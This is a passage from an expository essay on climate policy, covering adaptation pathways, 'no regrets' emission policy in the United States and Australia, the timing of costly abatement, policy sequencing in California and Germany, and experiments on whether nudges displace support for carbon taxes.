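Planners can drop that last assumption by deciding in stages. A staged plan, which they call an adaptation pathway, begins with flexible measures, many of them no-regret, and specifies later measures and the conditions that should trigger them. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, trace one origin of the idea to the Netherlands, where new climate scenarios had forced officials to revise regulations and update adaptation plans. Planners wanted a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios.

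Planners began to ask at what sea level a defence would stop being good enough, regardless of when the sea might reach it. Suppose a town's sea wall is adequate until the sea has risen by 40 centimetres. The town can improve its drains and warnings now, keep the land behind the wall free for a larger one, and measure the sea level each year. If a larger wall takes 15 years to plan and build, and the sea is rising by 5 millimetres a year, it will rise another 7.5 centimetres during the work. The town should begin when the rise reaches 32.5 centimetres, or 25 centimetres if the sea is rising twice as fast. People who disagree about the future rate can accept the same plan, because the town will use its measurements to decide when to begin.

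The barrier example shows what a staged plan can be worth. Suppose the town builds the drains now and adds the barrier only if it sees clear signs of severe change. Suppose also that the plan is worth 150 in the severe case instead of 200, because the barrier comes late. In the other two cases the town never builds the barrier, so it gains 2 or 8. The average is about 53, which is higher than the average for either measure alone.

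The plan loses this advantage if the delay reduces its value in the severe case below 100, because the town would then do better to build the barrier at once. It also loses the advantage if the town is unlikely enough to follow through. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that the town builds the barrier when the signs appear, the plan's average value falls to about 35, slightly less than that of building the barrier now. So if Preston and colleagues are right about single action bias, a no-regret first step can be worse than an ambitious one, even when the plan would be the best of the three if carried out in full.

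Naming the trigger in advance is supposed to make follow-through more likely. For American water managers in Austin, Las Vegas and Tampa Bay, agreed triggers such as lake levels made it possible to impose restrictions quickly and provided political support. One city in the 19-city study left physical triggers out of its drought plan to keep it flexible. The interviewee there considered its later drought declarations political, and the city stayed in drought status too long. But triggers can become outdated, as an interviewee in another city thought its drought definitions had. They were difficult to change because so many regulations relied on them.

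A city can act on a trigger for a watering ban much more easily than on one for building a flood barrier or moving a neighbourhood. Residents can put up with brown lawns for a summer, and the city can lift the ban when it rains. The drought record is therefore only modest evidence that governments will take a large, permanent step when a trigger is reached.

Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 papers on adaptation pathways and concluded that the approach was moving from theory into practice. Haasnoot had helped to develop the approach, and the team relied mostly on their own experience and on planning documents to judge how much it had improved decisions. They listed long-term planning and funding among the unsolved problems. A plan can specify the sea level at which a town should start building a larger wall, but the council in office when the sea reaches that level will have to find the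 money.

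## The charge that no regrets postponed costly emission cuts

Some governments started with cheap emission cuts around 1990, and in 1995 the IPCC gave them reasons to make more expensive ones. The United States and Australia had both made no regrets their official policy, and ten years later neither had a national limit on its emissions. Mark Jaccard, the Canadian energy economist, thinks the belief in profitable savings gave politicians an excuse to avoid taxes and regulations. Other critics make the same charge against no-regret policy in general.

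### No regrets under the first President Bush

George H. W. Bush promised action on climate change when he ran for president in 1988. He said people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were forgetting "the White House effect". According to E&E News, observers think his administration began to work against meaningful climate policy as soon as he took office.

In a February 1990 speech to an IPCC meeting in Washington, which Washington Monthly reprinted in part, Bush said he wanted to keep "matching policy commitments to emerging scientific knowledge" and to reconcile environmental protection with economic growth. He also wanted government to cooperate with industry instead of relying on "command, control, and compliance".

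Talks on a climate treaty began the next year. European governments wanted specific targets and dates for cutting carbon dioxide, on the model of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that set a timetable for phasing out CFCs. The Bush administration refused. In *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), Alan Hecht and Dennis Tirpak, two officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explained that the administration wanted governments to adopt only policies that were useful in their own right, to count every greenhouse gas and every source and sink, and to treat any targets as voluntary. The administration called the second principle the "comprehensive approach".

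C. Boyden Gray, the White House counsel, and the lawyer David Rivkin explained the administration's proposals for international environmental policy to a wider audience in *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (1991), published in the magazine Foreign Policy.

The administration's principles were consistent. They held that because nobody knew how much damage warming would do, a government should spend money only where it expected a return in any event. A binding target would break that rule, because it commits a country to a quantity of emission cuts whatever they cost. A no-regret programme includes only measures with no net cost and leaves the quantity open. The government could add steps as scientists learned more. Hecht and Tirpak also traced the comprehensive approach to the administration's liking for markets, and the refusal of binding targets to Republican views on government interference.

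There is a good economic argument for the comprehensive approach. Suppose a country can avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for $20 and capture a tonne of methane from its landfills for $110. If a tonne of methane warms the planet as much as 22 tonnes of carbon dioxide, capturing the methane costs only $5 per equivalent tonne. A country with a target for carbon dioxide alone would spend four times as much as it needed to. But the approach also lets a government take credit for rules, such as landfill standards, that it was already making for other reasons.

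The Europeans reluctantly accepted a treaty without binding targets. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which 154 countries signed in 1992, developed countries were only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy*, a history for the US Congress, Parker and Blodgett (2008) think the United States ratified the treaty partly because it was not binding and partly because analysts had suggested the country could meet the goal at little or no cost. The National Academies had estimated in 1991 that the United States could reduce or offset its emissions by 10 to 40 per cent cheaply or at a profit. The belief in no-regret measures therefore deserves some credit for the treaty, under which governments later negotiated binding targets.

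### What the American plans achieved

The Bush administration published its national plan in December 1992. The plan listed research, existing programmes and measures that officials expected to follow from a new energy law. It centred on voluntary EPA schemes such as Green Lights, which encouraged companies to install efficient lighting. Officials wrote that the plan "does not seek to identify or recommend additional policies".

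Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 1992 mainly in response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and Parker and Blodgett describe its effect on emissions as a bonus. That fits the idea of a no-regret measure, but it also means that Congress might well have passed much of the law even if nobody had worried about the climate.

President Clinton's Climate Change Action Plan of October 1993 set an explicit goal of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. It listed nearly 50 measures, most of them voluntary, including a "Golden Carrot" programme encouraging manufacturers to improve their equipment and a scheme for employers to offer staff cash instead of a parking space. Parker and Blodgett call this "industrial strength" no regrets, because Clinton expanded many of Bush's programmes and relied on the same claim that the savings would cover the costs.

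The table compares what officials expected for 2000 with what happened.

| Forecast | Greenhouse gas emissions in 2000, compared with 1990 |
|---|---|
| 1992, business as usual | +13% |
| 1992, with the Bush plan | +1.4% to +6% |
| 1993, with the Clinton plan | no change |
| 1997, with the revised Clinton plan | +13% |
| Actual result | about +14% |

Emissions rose about as much as officials in 1992 had expected under business as usual. The measures may still have limited the rise, because the economy grew faster than expected.

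In the 1997 revision, officials cut their estimate of what the Clinton plan's measures would save in 2000 by 33 million tonnes of carbon equivalent, from 109 million to 76 million. They also raised their forecast of emissions without the plan by 157 million tonnes, so growth accounted for about five-sixths of the shortfall. Even if the measures had saved the full 109 million tonnes, emissions would still have been roughly 11 per cent above the 1990 level. The administration blamed the growth, and also Congress for not fully funding the programmes.

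A binding limit would have forced the government to respond to this growth, either by tightening its policies or by paying for cuts elsewhere. Voluntary measures such as lighting schemes did not require anyone to find another 157 million tonnes of savings when the economy grew strongly for a few years.

Officials also chose voluntary measures because both administrations could run them without asking Congress for new powers. But many measures on the IPCC's 1995 list of possible no-regret policies, such as energy efficiency standards, require regulation. The American record is therefore better evidence of what a mainly voluntary version of no-regret policy achieves than of what a government could achieve by adopting every measure that pays for itself.

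### The 2002 intensity target and the free-market version

In 2001 President George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol. He had already decided against mandatory caps on carbon dioxide from power stations. At a press conference that March, reported in AIP's *Global Climate Change* (2001), he explained that the country was in an energy crisis and could not move enough natural gas to replace its coal.

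The following February he announced a voluntary target to cut greenhouse gas intensity, the emissions a country produces per unit of economic output, by 18 per cent by 2012. The climate policy group C2ES calculated that total emissions would still rise by 12 per cent. Both can happen if the economy grows by about 37 per cent, because 1.37 times the output at 0.82 times the intensity gives 1.12 times the emissions.

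The target required little change. Intensity had already fallen by 21 per cent in the 1980s and 16 per cent in the 1990s, as factories became more efficient and the economy shifted towards services. Parker and Blodgett report that three-quarters of the planned improvement would have come from existing trends. They see the same emphasis on economic growth as in the first Bush administration's policy, with one large difference: the new president did not claim that his plan would return emissions to their 1990 level.

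Bush also proposed to expand a programme in which companies reported their own emission cuts. Under the programme, 222 companies and other organisations reported direct cuts for 2000 equal to 2.7 per cent of national emissions. Companies had wide discretion over how to calculate their cuts and did not need outside verification. Some of the cuts may have been counted twice, and most emitters reported nothing.

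Jonathan Adler's free-market programme of 2000 would have measured success in a similar way. He wanted the government to remove regulations that obstruct new technology, end energy subsidies, and deregulate electricity and transport. Letting airlines choose their own routes, for example, might reduce energy use per flight by up to 17 per cent. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's summary, these steps "may not significantly reduce total greenhouse-gas emissions", though they would reduce emissions per unit of output.

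Adler did not see that as a failure. He compared climate policy to insurance and argued that insurance is not worth buying if the premium exceeds the protection. He thought economic growth was better insurance because a richer society copes better with disasters of every kind. If someone later showed that emission controls were justified, the earlier reforms would make them easier to meet.

Critics accuse no-regret policy of postponing costly emission cuts. Adler openly recommended postponing them until the case for controls was much stronger. The critics disagree with him about whether a country can safely wait for that evidence, which depends on how quickly it could cut emissions once it decided to.

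### Australia's guiding principle

Australia began with a much tougher target than the United States. In October 1990 Bob Hawke's Labor government adopted an interim goal of holding emissions at their 1988 level by 2000 and cutting them by 20 per cent by 2005. According to a Parliament of Australia chronology, the cabinet first rejected the 20 per cent cut, then accepted it on condition that it did not come at the expense of the economy.

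Mascher and Hodgkinson (2013), in *Australia*, quote the government's condition that it would not take measures that had "net adverse economic impacts nationally or on Australia's trade competitiveness" unless other major emitters took similar action. In practice, this limited the government to no-regret measures and ruled out most ways of meeting its promise to cut emissions by a fifth.

The next Labor prime minister, Paul Keating, inherited the condition. His government's 1992 strategy relied largely on voluntary measures designed to disturb any industry or region as little as possible. In 1994 officials told the cabinet that Australia was likely to achieve only 46 to 53 per cent of its target by 2000, according to the Goulburn Post's *'We didn't know exactly what we needed to do'*. Australia still kept no regrets as its guiding principle for another 13 years.

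John Howard, a conservative, became prime minister in 1996. At Kyoto his government won permission for Australia's emissions to rise to 8 per cent above their 1990 level. It also won a clause that let Australia count emissions from land clearing in its 1990 total. Australians had cleared an unusually large area of land that year, and state governments had since restricted clearing.

A hypothetical example shows how far the land-clearing clause let other emissions rise. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990, 80 from fuel, industry and farming and 20 from land clearing, and its target is 108. If it almost stops clearing land, cutting those emissions to 1 unit, its other emissions can rise from 80 to 107, or by about a third, without the country missing its target. Australia seems to have been on a similar course. According to estimates cited by Mascher and Hodgkinson, its direct emissions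 were expected to grow by about 33 per cent between 1990 and 2010.

Howard went beyond voluntary measures. His government passed a law requiring a certain amount of renewable energy and set up the world's first government agency devoted solely to greenhouse gases. But he refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, even though Australia's target was generous, because he thought it would unfairly hurt an economy that depended on coal. By then the phrase "no regrets" was so closely associated with Australian policy that Bulkeley (2001) chose *No regrets* as the title of a study of how the country weighed its economy against the environment.

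State governments lost patience first. New South Wales introduced one of the world's earliest mandatory emissions trading schemes in 2003, and by 2006 the states were discussing a national scheme with or without the national government. A severe drought, the Stern Review of the economics of climate change and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* raised public concern. Howard promised a national trading scheme in July 2007 and lost office that November. Australia introduced a carbon price in July 2012, and a later government repealed it in 2014.

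### Why the cheapest measures first can be the wrong order

Postponing the costly measures can do harm because a country often can't take them quickly later. The economists Adrien Vogt-Schilb and Stéphane Hallegatte showed why in *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (2013). They point out that a cost curve ranks measures by cost but doesn't separately show how long each one takes to carry out.

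Suppose a country has two options. Option A is cheap and quickly cuts annual emissions by 20 units. Option B is expensive and can eventually cut them by 80, but the country can add only 4 units of it each year, because it has to train workers, build factories and wait for old equipment to wear out. The country wants a cut of 90 units by year 25. Option A provides 20, so B has to provide the other 70, which takes 17.5 years. The country must start B within 7.5 years.

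The table shows the effect of starting B at different times, assuming the country adopts A at once.

| Years before B starts | Annual cut by year 10 | Annual cut by year 25 | Total cut over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 1,700 |
| 7.5 | 30 | 90 | about 1,110 |
| 15 | 20 | 60 | 700 |
| Never | 20 | 20 | 500 |

If the country waits until year 15, it will have cut emissions by only 60 units by year 25 and won't reach 90 until halfway through year 33. More money would not help if the limit of 4 units a year is physical. Total emissions matter as well as the final rate, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air.

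Now suppose the government also has a target of 20 for year 10. Option A alone would meet it. Ministers could then truthfully report that they had met the target at the lowest cost, although they had already missed the last date for starting B. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte were thinking of the European Union, which wanted to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 and 75 per cent by 2050. They warned that using only the cheapest measures for the first target could make the second too expensive to reach.

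Option A does no harm in this example, and the country should adopt it at once. The mistake is to leave B until later. The definition of a no-regret measure does not require this delay, but a government that accepts only no-regret measures delays B by default.

Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte tested the idea in a simple model of emissions from 2000 to 2050. The cheap option costs $30 a tonne and takes 25 years to implement fully, and the deep option costs $60 a tonne and takes 70 years. A planner has to keep total emissions below a limit at the lowest present cost. With a limit of 175 billion tonnes, about two-thirds of the model's emissions without a limit, the planner starts the deep option in 2023, four years before the cheap one reaches its full potential. With a limit of 130 billion tonnes, the planner has to start both in 2000.

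Under a loose limit of 210 billion tonnes, by contrast, the planner does nothing until 2011 and starts the deep option only in 2040, because putting off a cost reduces its present value. Whether the model supports delay or haste therefore depends on how much the world needs to cut. But the planner would have no reason to delay a true no-regret measure, because waiting only postpones its savings.

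Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte chose the speeds in the model for illustration because they lacked reliable data, and they assumed that spending more could not make either option faster. They also held the cost of each option constant. If B became much cheaper over time without anyone building it, there would be more reason to wait, but if it became cheaper because people were building it, waiting would mean losing some of that cost reduction.

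*When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017) replaced the fixed speed limit with costs that rise the faster a country cuts emissions. Retrofitting every building in three months, for example, would cost far more than doing it over 30 years. The paper compared this model with an older kind in which a planner can choose any level of emission cuts each year, regardless of the year before. In the older model, the best plan was to spend $100 billion in the first year and immediately cut about 40 per cent of the world's emissions, which nobody could do. In the new model, the best plan was to spend $300 billion in the first year and cut less than a tenth as much, because most of the money went into equipment that would reduce emissions for decades.

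In the same simulation, it could be better to pay $25 a tonne to cut emissions in industry than $15 a tonne in buildings. Industry had more emissions to remove and was more expensive to change, so it needed more time. Someone using a cost curve to pick the cheapest measures first would have chosen buildings.

The timing argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that the country needs a cut of 90. It assumes a later target, whose size depends on the dangers that no-regret measures let people avoid discussing. But it does show doubters how much unneeded work the country would risk by keeping the option open. If the country starts B after 7.5 years and learns in year 12 that the danger is small, it can stop, having built 18 units it didn't need. If it waits and learns that the danger is large, it can't recover the lost years.

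### Cheap measures that block better ones

A cheap measure can also make a costly one harder. Suppose a coal-fired power station emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and is due to close in 15 years, when its owner plans to replace it with wind farms. A refit would pay for itself by saving coal, cut annual emissions by a fifth, and extend the station's life to 30 years from now. The station would emit 150 million tonnes before closing without the refit, and 240 million with it. The refit therefore passes the usual no-regret test but increases total emissions.

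The refit is a case of lock-in. In 2001 the IPCC mentioned a broader definition of no regrets, under which a policy must not prevent better outcomes later. That definition would exclude the refit, but mitigation researchers had not adopted it.

One likely reason is that the broader definition is hard to apply. A government would have to predict which later options a policy might close off and decide whether those options were better. The wind farms are better than the refitted power station mainly because they do less damage to the climate, so someone who expects no such damage may prefer the refit. The broader definition therefore brings back the disagreement that no-regret measures were supposed to avoid, though the narrow one avoids it only by leaving out lock-in.

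Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte's work offers a partial solution. Planners could report how long each measure takes alongside its cost and potential. People who disagree about the climate could still agree that a railway takes 20 years to build, and they would then know how long they could wait before deciding whether to build it.

### Promises of later technology

The cheap measures that governments adopted made it easier to wait, and so did promises of future technology. The environmental researchers Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson studied how these promises had affected climate targets since about 1990. McLaren summarises their argument in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* (2020).

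They divide the history into five phases by how negotiators expressed the goal. At Rio in 1992 the goal was to stabilise greenhouse gases, and at Kyoto in 1997 it was percentage cuts in emissions. Later phases used concentrations of carbon dioxide, total carbon budgets and finally limits on temperature. In each phase, hopes for new technology, or much wider use of existing technology, made the goal look affordable. The first hope was for a large expansion of nuclear power. Energy efficiency and cleaner fuels were prominent around the time of Kyoto, followed by equipment to capture carbon dioxide from power stations. Bioenergy with carbon capture, which means burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, came later.

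McLaren and Markusson call these "technologies of prevarication". McLaren writes that none of the main ones delivered close to what their supporters first projected. High costs and public opposition held back nuclear power and carbon capture, while growing plants for energy threatened to take land from food and wildlife. By the time these problems became clear, modellers needed the technologies to meet the targets in their scenarios.

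Part of the explanation is that economists discount future costs. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $60, and removing a tonne from the air in 30 years costs $200. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the later removal costs only about $46 in today's money, so a model that minimises cost selects it. McLaren says the pattern doesn't rely on deliberate efforts to slow action, although fossil fuel companies often favour such technologies.

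The first Bush plan and the Clinton plan fit this pattern in one respect, because officials predicted that efficiency would keep emissions near their 1990 level, which made stronger policies seem unnecessary. But people can adopt a no-regret measure now, unlike a promised technology, and it saves something even if it saves less than expected. McLaren and Markusson also argue that governments that want to wait look for a promise, which then makes waiting easier. Their history shows promises and delay occurring together and plausibly explains how each encourages the other, but it can't show how much sooner governments would have acted without the promises.

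### Other explanations for the delay

The United States and Australia would probably have been slow to adopt costly measures even without the idea of no regrets, if only because of the expense. Hecht and Tirpak report that economic studies of the possible costs greatly influenced American policymakers, and that the administration rejected targets largely because of projected economic effects.

The Senate was at least as cautious. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set limits for developed countries without also setting them for developing ones. Parker and Blodgett read the vote as a call to re-examine the National Academies' claim that emission cuts would be cheap. If they are right, many senators had never accepted the no-regret argument, so it can hardly have made them complacent.

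Industries that expected to lose money also had influence. A Los Angeles Times report from July 1990, which Washington Monthly quotes, compared Bush's policies on ozone depletion and global warming. Chemical companies such as DuPont stood to profit from replacements for ozone-damaging substances, and they urged him to support an international fund to help poor countries buy the replacements. He agreed, partly because his secretary of state warned that refusing would harm relations with Europe. On global warming, his aides thought the science was shaky and feared that burning less coal and oil would put American industry at a disadvantage.

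The ozone case suggests that business interests mattered, since Bush chose differently when an important industry supported controls. But his aides also thought the evidence on warming was weaker, which could help explain the difference. Bush did not insist on no regrets for every environmental problem. In November 1990 he signed a Clean Air Act that imposed new controls on acid rain. He seems to have applied the principle to climate change because he already doubted the case for doing more.

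Coal was also a factor in Australia. The Conversation's *Cabinet papers 1990-91* reports that records from those years show a clear determination not to damage the country's coal revenue. Ministers had this concern when they attached the no-regret condition to their target, so the condition may have expressed their reluctance rather than caused it.

Another explanation is free riding. A country pays the whole cost of its own emission cuts but receives only a small part of the benefit, because the climate is shared. Australia produced about 1.5 per cent of the world's emissions in 2005. Suppose it could spend $1 billion on cuts that would prevent $5 billion of damage worldwide, including $100 million in Australia. The world would gain $4 billion, but Australia would lose $900 million unless other countries did something in return.

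Both governments made this argument. Australia's 1990 condition referred to "similar action" by other emitters, and the US Senate wanted commitments from developing countries. *Practical Climate Change Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, states that the United States and China would not join a serious climate regime without each other.

Free riding makes the charge against no regrets especially hard to test. A country that cares only about its own interests will adopt measures that pay for themselves at home and refuse nearly all others. The United States and Australia did roughly that, and they would have done the same even if the phrase "no regrets" had never influenced anyone. Free riding and the influence of no regrets would therefore both lead a country to adopt cheap measures without costly ones.

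Comparing countries offers a limited test of this charge. If the no-regret principle was the main cause of delay, countries that set firmer targets should have done much better. Several European governments set such targets in the early 1990s, but by 1995 Hecht and Tirpak reported that some of them, and some other rich countries, had been unable to meet their original goals. Japan expected its carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 3.1 per cent between 1990 and 2000, and Canada also expected to miss its target. These were early results and forecasts, but they suggest that governments with quite different principles found it difficult to cut emissions.

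The Australian states had been under the same national no-regrets policy for over a decade when New South Wales began emissions trading, so a long period of no-regret measures did not eliminate demand for stronger ones. National policy changed a few years later, after the public became more worried. A defender of no regrets could say that this is how the policy should work, with costly measures following once enough people see the need. A critic could answer that the national change took 17 years, and that the changes needed for a low-carbon economy had not begun in the meantime.

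The historical record therefore gives little support to the strongest form of the charge, that governments would have made costly cuts in the 1990s if they had not had cheap ones to offer. It better supports a narrower claim, that an overoptimistic forecast made costly measures harder to justify. In 1993 the Clinton administration told Americans that voluntary, mostly painless measures would return emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. While that forecast stood, anyone who proposed a tax or a binding limit to meet the goal had to explain why the country needed one. Officials corrected the forecast in 1997, too late for any new plan to close the gap of 188 million tonnes cheaply in the three years left.

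## Whether easy measures lead to costly ones or replace them

The United States and Australia adopted easy measures around 1990 and put off the costly ones for more than a decade. Some political scientists and economists argue that easy measures can also help bring about costly ones. They recommend policy sequencing, in which early policies lower the obstacles to stricter later ones. For example, a government that can't pass a carbon tax now would look for a measure it can pass that will make the tax easier to pass in ten years.

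### How an early policy can clear the way

Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey and colleagues made this case in *Science* in 2015. According to *How to beat the climate crisis* (2015), a University of California, Berkeley press release, they advised governments to start with policies that concentrate benefits on a few well-organised firms and investors, such as guaranteed prices for renewable electricity. They argued that those firms would later support a carbon price. In a passage quoted in Grist's *Want a global carbon price*, they said that providing economic benefits helps governments make effective policy in a way that penalising polluters does not.

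The argument depends on who has a reason to lobby. Suppose a carbon tax would cost each of 100 factories $1 million a year and give each of 10 million people $20 a year in benefits. The country would gain $100 million a year, but every factory owner would fight the tax and hardly anyone would campaign for $20. A subsidy can reverse this. If 50 solar companies gain $2 million each and 10 million electricity customers pay $10 each, the companies will defend the subsidy and few customers will notice it. If the government later proposes a carbon tax, the solar companies will have a reason to support it, because it would raise their competitors' costs.

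Kelsey calls the repeated version of this process a "green spiral". As Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains, a growing clean energy industry supports more ambitious policy, which makes the industry grow further. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), an American think tank, makes the related argument that carbon taxes need a sequence suited to each country's economy.

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to four obstacles. Stricter policies may cost too much, their opponents may be better organised than their supporters, the government may lack the expertise or legal powers to carry them out, and other countries may free ride. An early policy can reduce any of these obstacles. For example, a subsidy can make a new technology cheaper, and an agency may learn enough from running a simple programme to run a harder one.

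Pahle and colleagues also set a demanding test for claims about sequencing. They require evidence not only that an easy policy came before a strict one, but that an obstacle existed, that the early policy helped to remove it, and that the government adopted the stricter policy as a result. They admit that this is very hard to establish, and they used California and Germany to develop hypotheses, not to prove them. Four of the eight also wrote the 2015 article in Science, so their report is not independent support for it. They published a journal version in 2018 as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*.

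### From smog to carbon in California

California began acting against air pollution in the 1960s and took up energy conservation and renewable energy in the 1970s and 1980s. The state passed its first major climate law, on emissions from new cars, in 2002. By then its Air Resources Board had been regulating air quality for decades and had expert staff and a long, sometimes contentious relationship with the legislature. After passing a broader climate law in 2006, the state introduced a cap-and-trade scheme, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits.

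The early policies also changed what businesses wanted. Renewable energy companies grew, and electricity utilities began to own wind and solar farms or buy power from them under long contracts. In 2010 opponents of the state's greenhouse gas rules put a measure on the ballot that would in effect have repealed them. Green businesses campaigned prominently against the measure, and voters rejected it. This is the closest either case comes to direct evidence that an early policy created defenders for a later one, though some voters presumably rejected the measure for other reasons.

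The smog rules are also the best example in this history of measures that were worth taking for other reasons and later helped with costly emission cuts. Californians got cleaner air whether or not the climate was changing, so the rules were no-regret measures if the health gains covered their cost. Because the rules were binding, enforcing them gave the board experience and authority that it could use again. The American lighting schemes of the 1990s were voluntary, so the officials who ran them learned much less about regulating unwilling companies.

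California's policies also spread. Federal law lets the state request permission to set vehicle standards stricter than the national ones, and other states can then copy them. Pahle and colleagues report that this has happened repeatedly and has led to tighter federal standards. This somewhat reduces the free-rider problem, because other governments sometimes follow the state that acts first.

However, much of the evidence that policy became stricter is that governments raised their targets. California raised its goal for renewable electricity from 20 per cent to 33 per cent by 2020, and then to 50 per cent by 2030. Germany raised its goal from 20 to 30 per cent by 2020, and then to at least 80 per cent by 2050. Nahm and Meckling (2019) warn that governments are quick to announce such goals but often fail to adopt policies that would meet them, particularly when powerful industries resist.

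### What Germany's solar subsidies cost and achieved

Germany founded its environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, mainly to deal with nuclear safety. The ministry knew little about energy policy until 1991, when it took charge of a law supporting renewable electricity. Its staff used what they learned from running it to design a larger scheme in 2000. The economics ministry, which tended to promote established energy companies, might still have blocked further support, but in 2002 the environment minister won control of renewable energy policy.

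The 2000 law set a feed-in tariff, a guaranteed long-term price for anyone who generated renewable electricity. Customers paid for it through a surcharge on their bills. Officials already knew that new energy technologies become cheaper as companies gain experience, and they made lower costs one of the law's stated goals. They expected the guaranteed price to create a protected market where companies could gain that experience.

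Solar power initially needed support of about 500 euros per megawatt-hour. The government didn't limit how many panels people could install, and after a rush of installations the surcharge rose from 35.9 euros per megawatt-hour in 2012 to 52.7 euros in 2013. For a household using 3.5 megawatt-hours a year, the annual surcharge rose from about 126 to 184 euros. The public complained, and in 2014 the government changed the scheme. From 2017 it used auctions to set the level of support.

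By then the cost of power from large solar installations had fallen to about 70 euros per megawatt-hour. (Pahle and colleagues print 7 euros, apparently a slip for 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.) This lowered the cost of cutting emissions. Suppose, for example, that coal power costs 40 euros and emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Replacing it with solar at 500 euros per megawatt-hour costs 575 euros for each tonne avoided, while replacing it with solar at 70 euros costs about 38. If cleaner air is worth 30 euros per megawatt-hour, the net cost at the lower price is zero, and solar power becomes a no-regret measure.

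The tariffs failed the no-regret test when Germany adopted them, but they helped make solar power cheap, which gave later governments more no-regret measures to choose from. In its 2022 assessment of mitigation, the IPCC estimated that measures costing $100 a tonne or less could cut emissions by at least half of the 2019 level by 2030. Measures costing less than $20 a tonne made up more than half of that potential, and solar and wind power were among the largest. The IPCC estimated that much of the solar and wind potential would cost less over its lifetime than the conventional alternative.

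Critics of no regrets can use this history to argue that waiting for solar power to pay for itself might have meant waiting much longer. Defenders can use it to argue that a no-regret policy is now far more ambitious than it was in 1990, and that it appeals even to free riders.

Germany deserves only part of the credit, since Pahle and colleagues think global markets drove most of the later cost reductions, and other countries subsidised solar power too. Germany also kept only some of the gains, because its wind companies prospered but its solar manufacturers declined dramatically. The tariffs might have paid for themselves even without any climate benefit if the savings to electricity customers around the world are counted. But German households bore the cost, and nobody in 2000 could be sure how far prices would fall.

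### Whether an easy policy lowers support for a carbon tax

The opposite possibility is displacement, in which a costly measure loses support because a cheap one has taken its place. For a long time people argued about this without much evidence. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein recall how they came to test it. The economist Richard Thaler, who helped to popularise nudges, had remarked that the only reference given for the idea of displacement was a newspaper commentary by Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. Hagmann and Ho read the commentary and were puzzled that nobody had tested what seemed to be a factual question.

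A nudge steers people without forbidding anything or costing them much. The nudge in these experiments, published in 2019, would enrol households in a green electricity plan unless they opted out. Participants imagined they were policymakers and decided whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose the tax or nothing, while others could also choose the nudge, alone or with the tax. In later experiments, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied. The table shows the share of participants who supported the tax.

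| Experiment | Tax alone, or tax first | Nudge also available, or nudge first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | 70% | 55% |
| 800 online participants, tax described neutrally | 72% | 63% |
| Same experiment, tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| 802 online participants, tax described as painful | 45% | 26% |
| Same experiment, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 online participants, order varied | 61% | 43% |
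| 641 graduates of a public policy school, order varied | 76% | 59% |
| 757 online participants, order varied | 70% | 60% |

The three differences of 8 to 10 percentage points could be due to chance, but the experiments together show a clear effect. The pension nudge made no difference, so participants weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. Support for the green nudge was the same when participants had considered the tax first, which counts against explaining the effect by the single action bias that worried Preston and colleagues. The effect also appeared among the policy graduates despite their expertise, and more than half of them had held a job that influenced public policy.

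Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem without paying much. On average, participants rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, some of those who considered the nudge first learned how little it would achieve. The tax was supported by 72 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent of those who had not been told. Another group learned that the government could use the revenue from the tax to lower other taxes, and 73 per cent of them supported it. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge.

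People made these hypothetical choices in a few minutes, whereas a real government adopts an easy policy and sees its effects over years. Still, even a small amount of displacement could matter. Suppose a nudge would cut emissions by 1 million tonnes a year and a tax would cut them by 20 million. If the nudge lowers the tax's chance of passing from 40 to 35 per cent, the expected cut from the tax falls by 1 million tonnes a year, which cancels out the nudge's benefit.

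Thinking about one's own good behaviour can have a similar effect. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where households had been saving energy since the Fukushima nuclear accident. People he asked to report their energy-saving actions were less likely to support a higher carbon tax. The effect was larger among those who had done more, which fits the idea that they felt they had already made enough progress.

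Knook and colleagues surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports that people prompted to think about low-cost actions were less supportive of national climate policy for farming. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* adds that the prompt was more likely to reduce support for climate policy than for policy to protect wildlife. As with the pension nudge, the prompt mainly reduced support for policies on the same problem.

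Other researchers have found much less displacement. In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber report that reflecting on sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy appeared to impose costs on individuals and not on industry. The Japanese tax and Hagmann's carbon tax would both probably have raised people's own bills, so the studies conflict less than they seem to.

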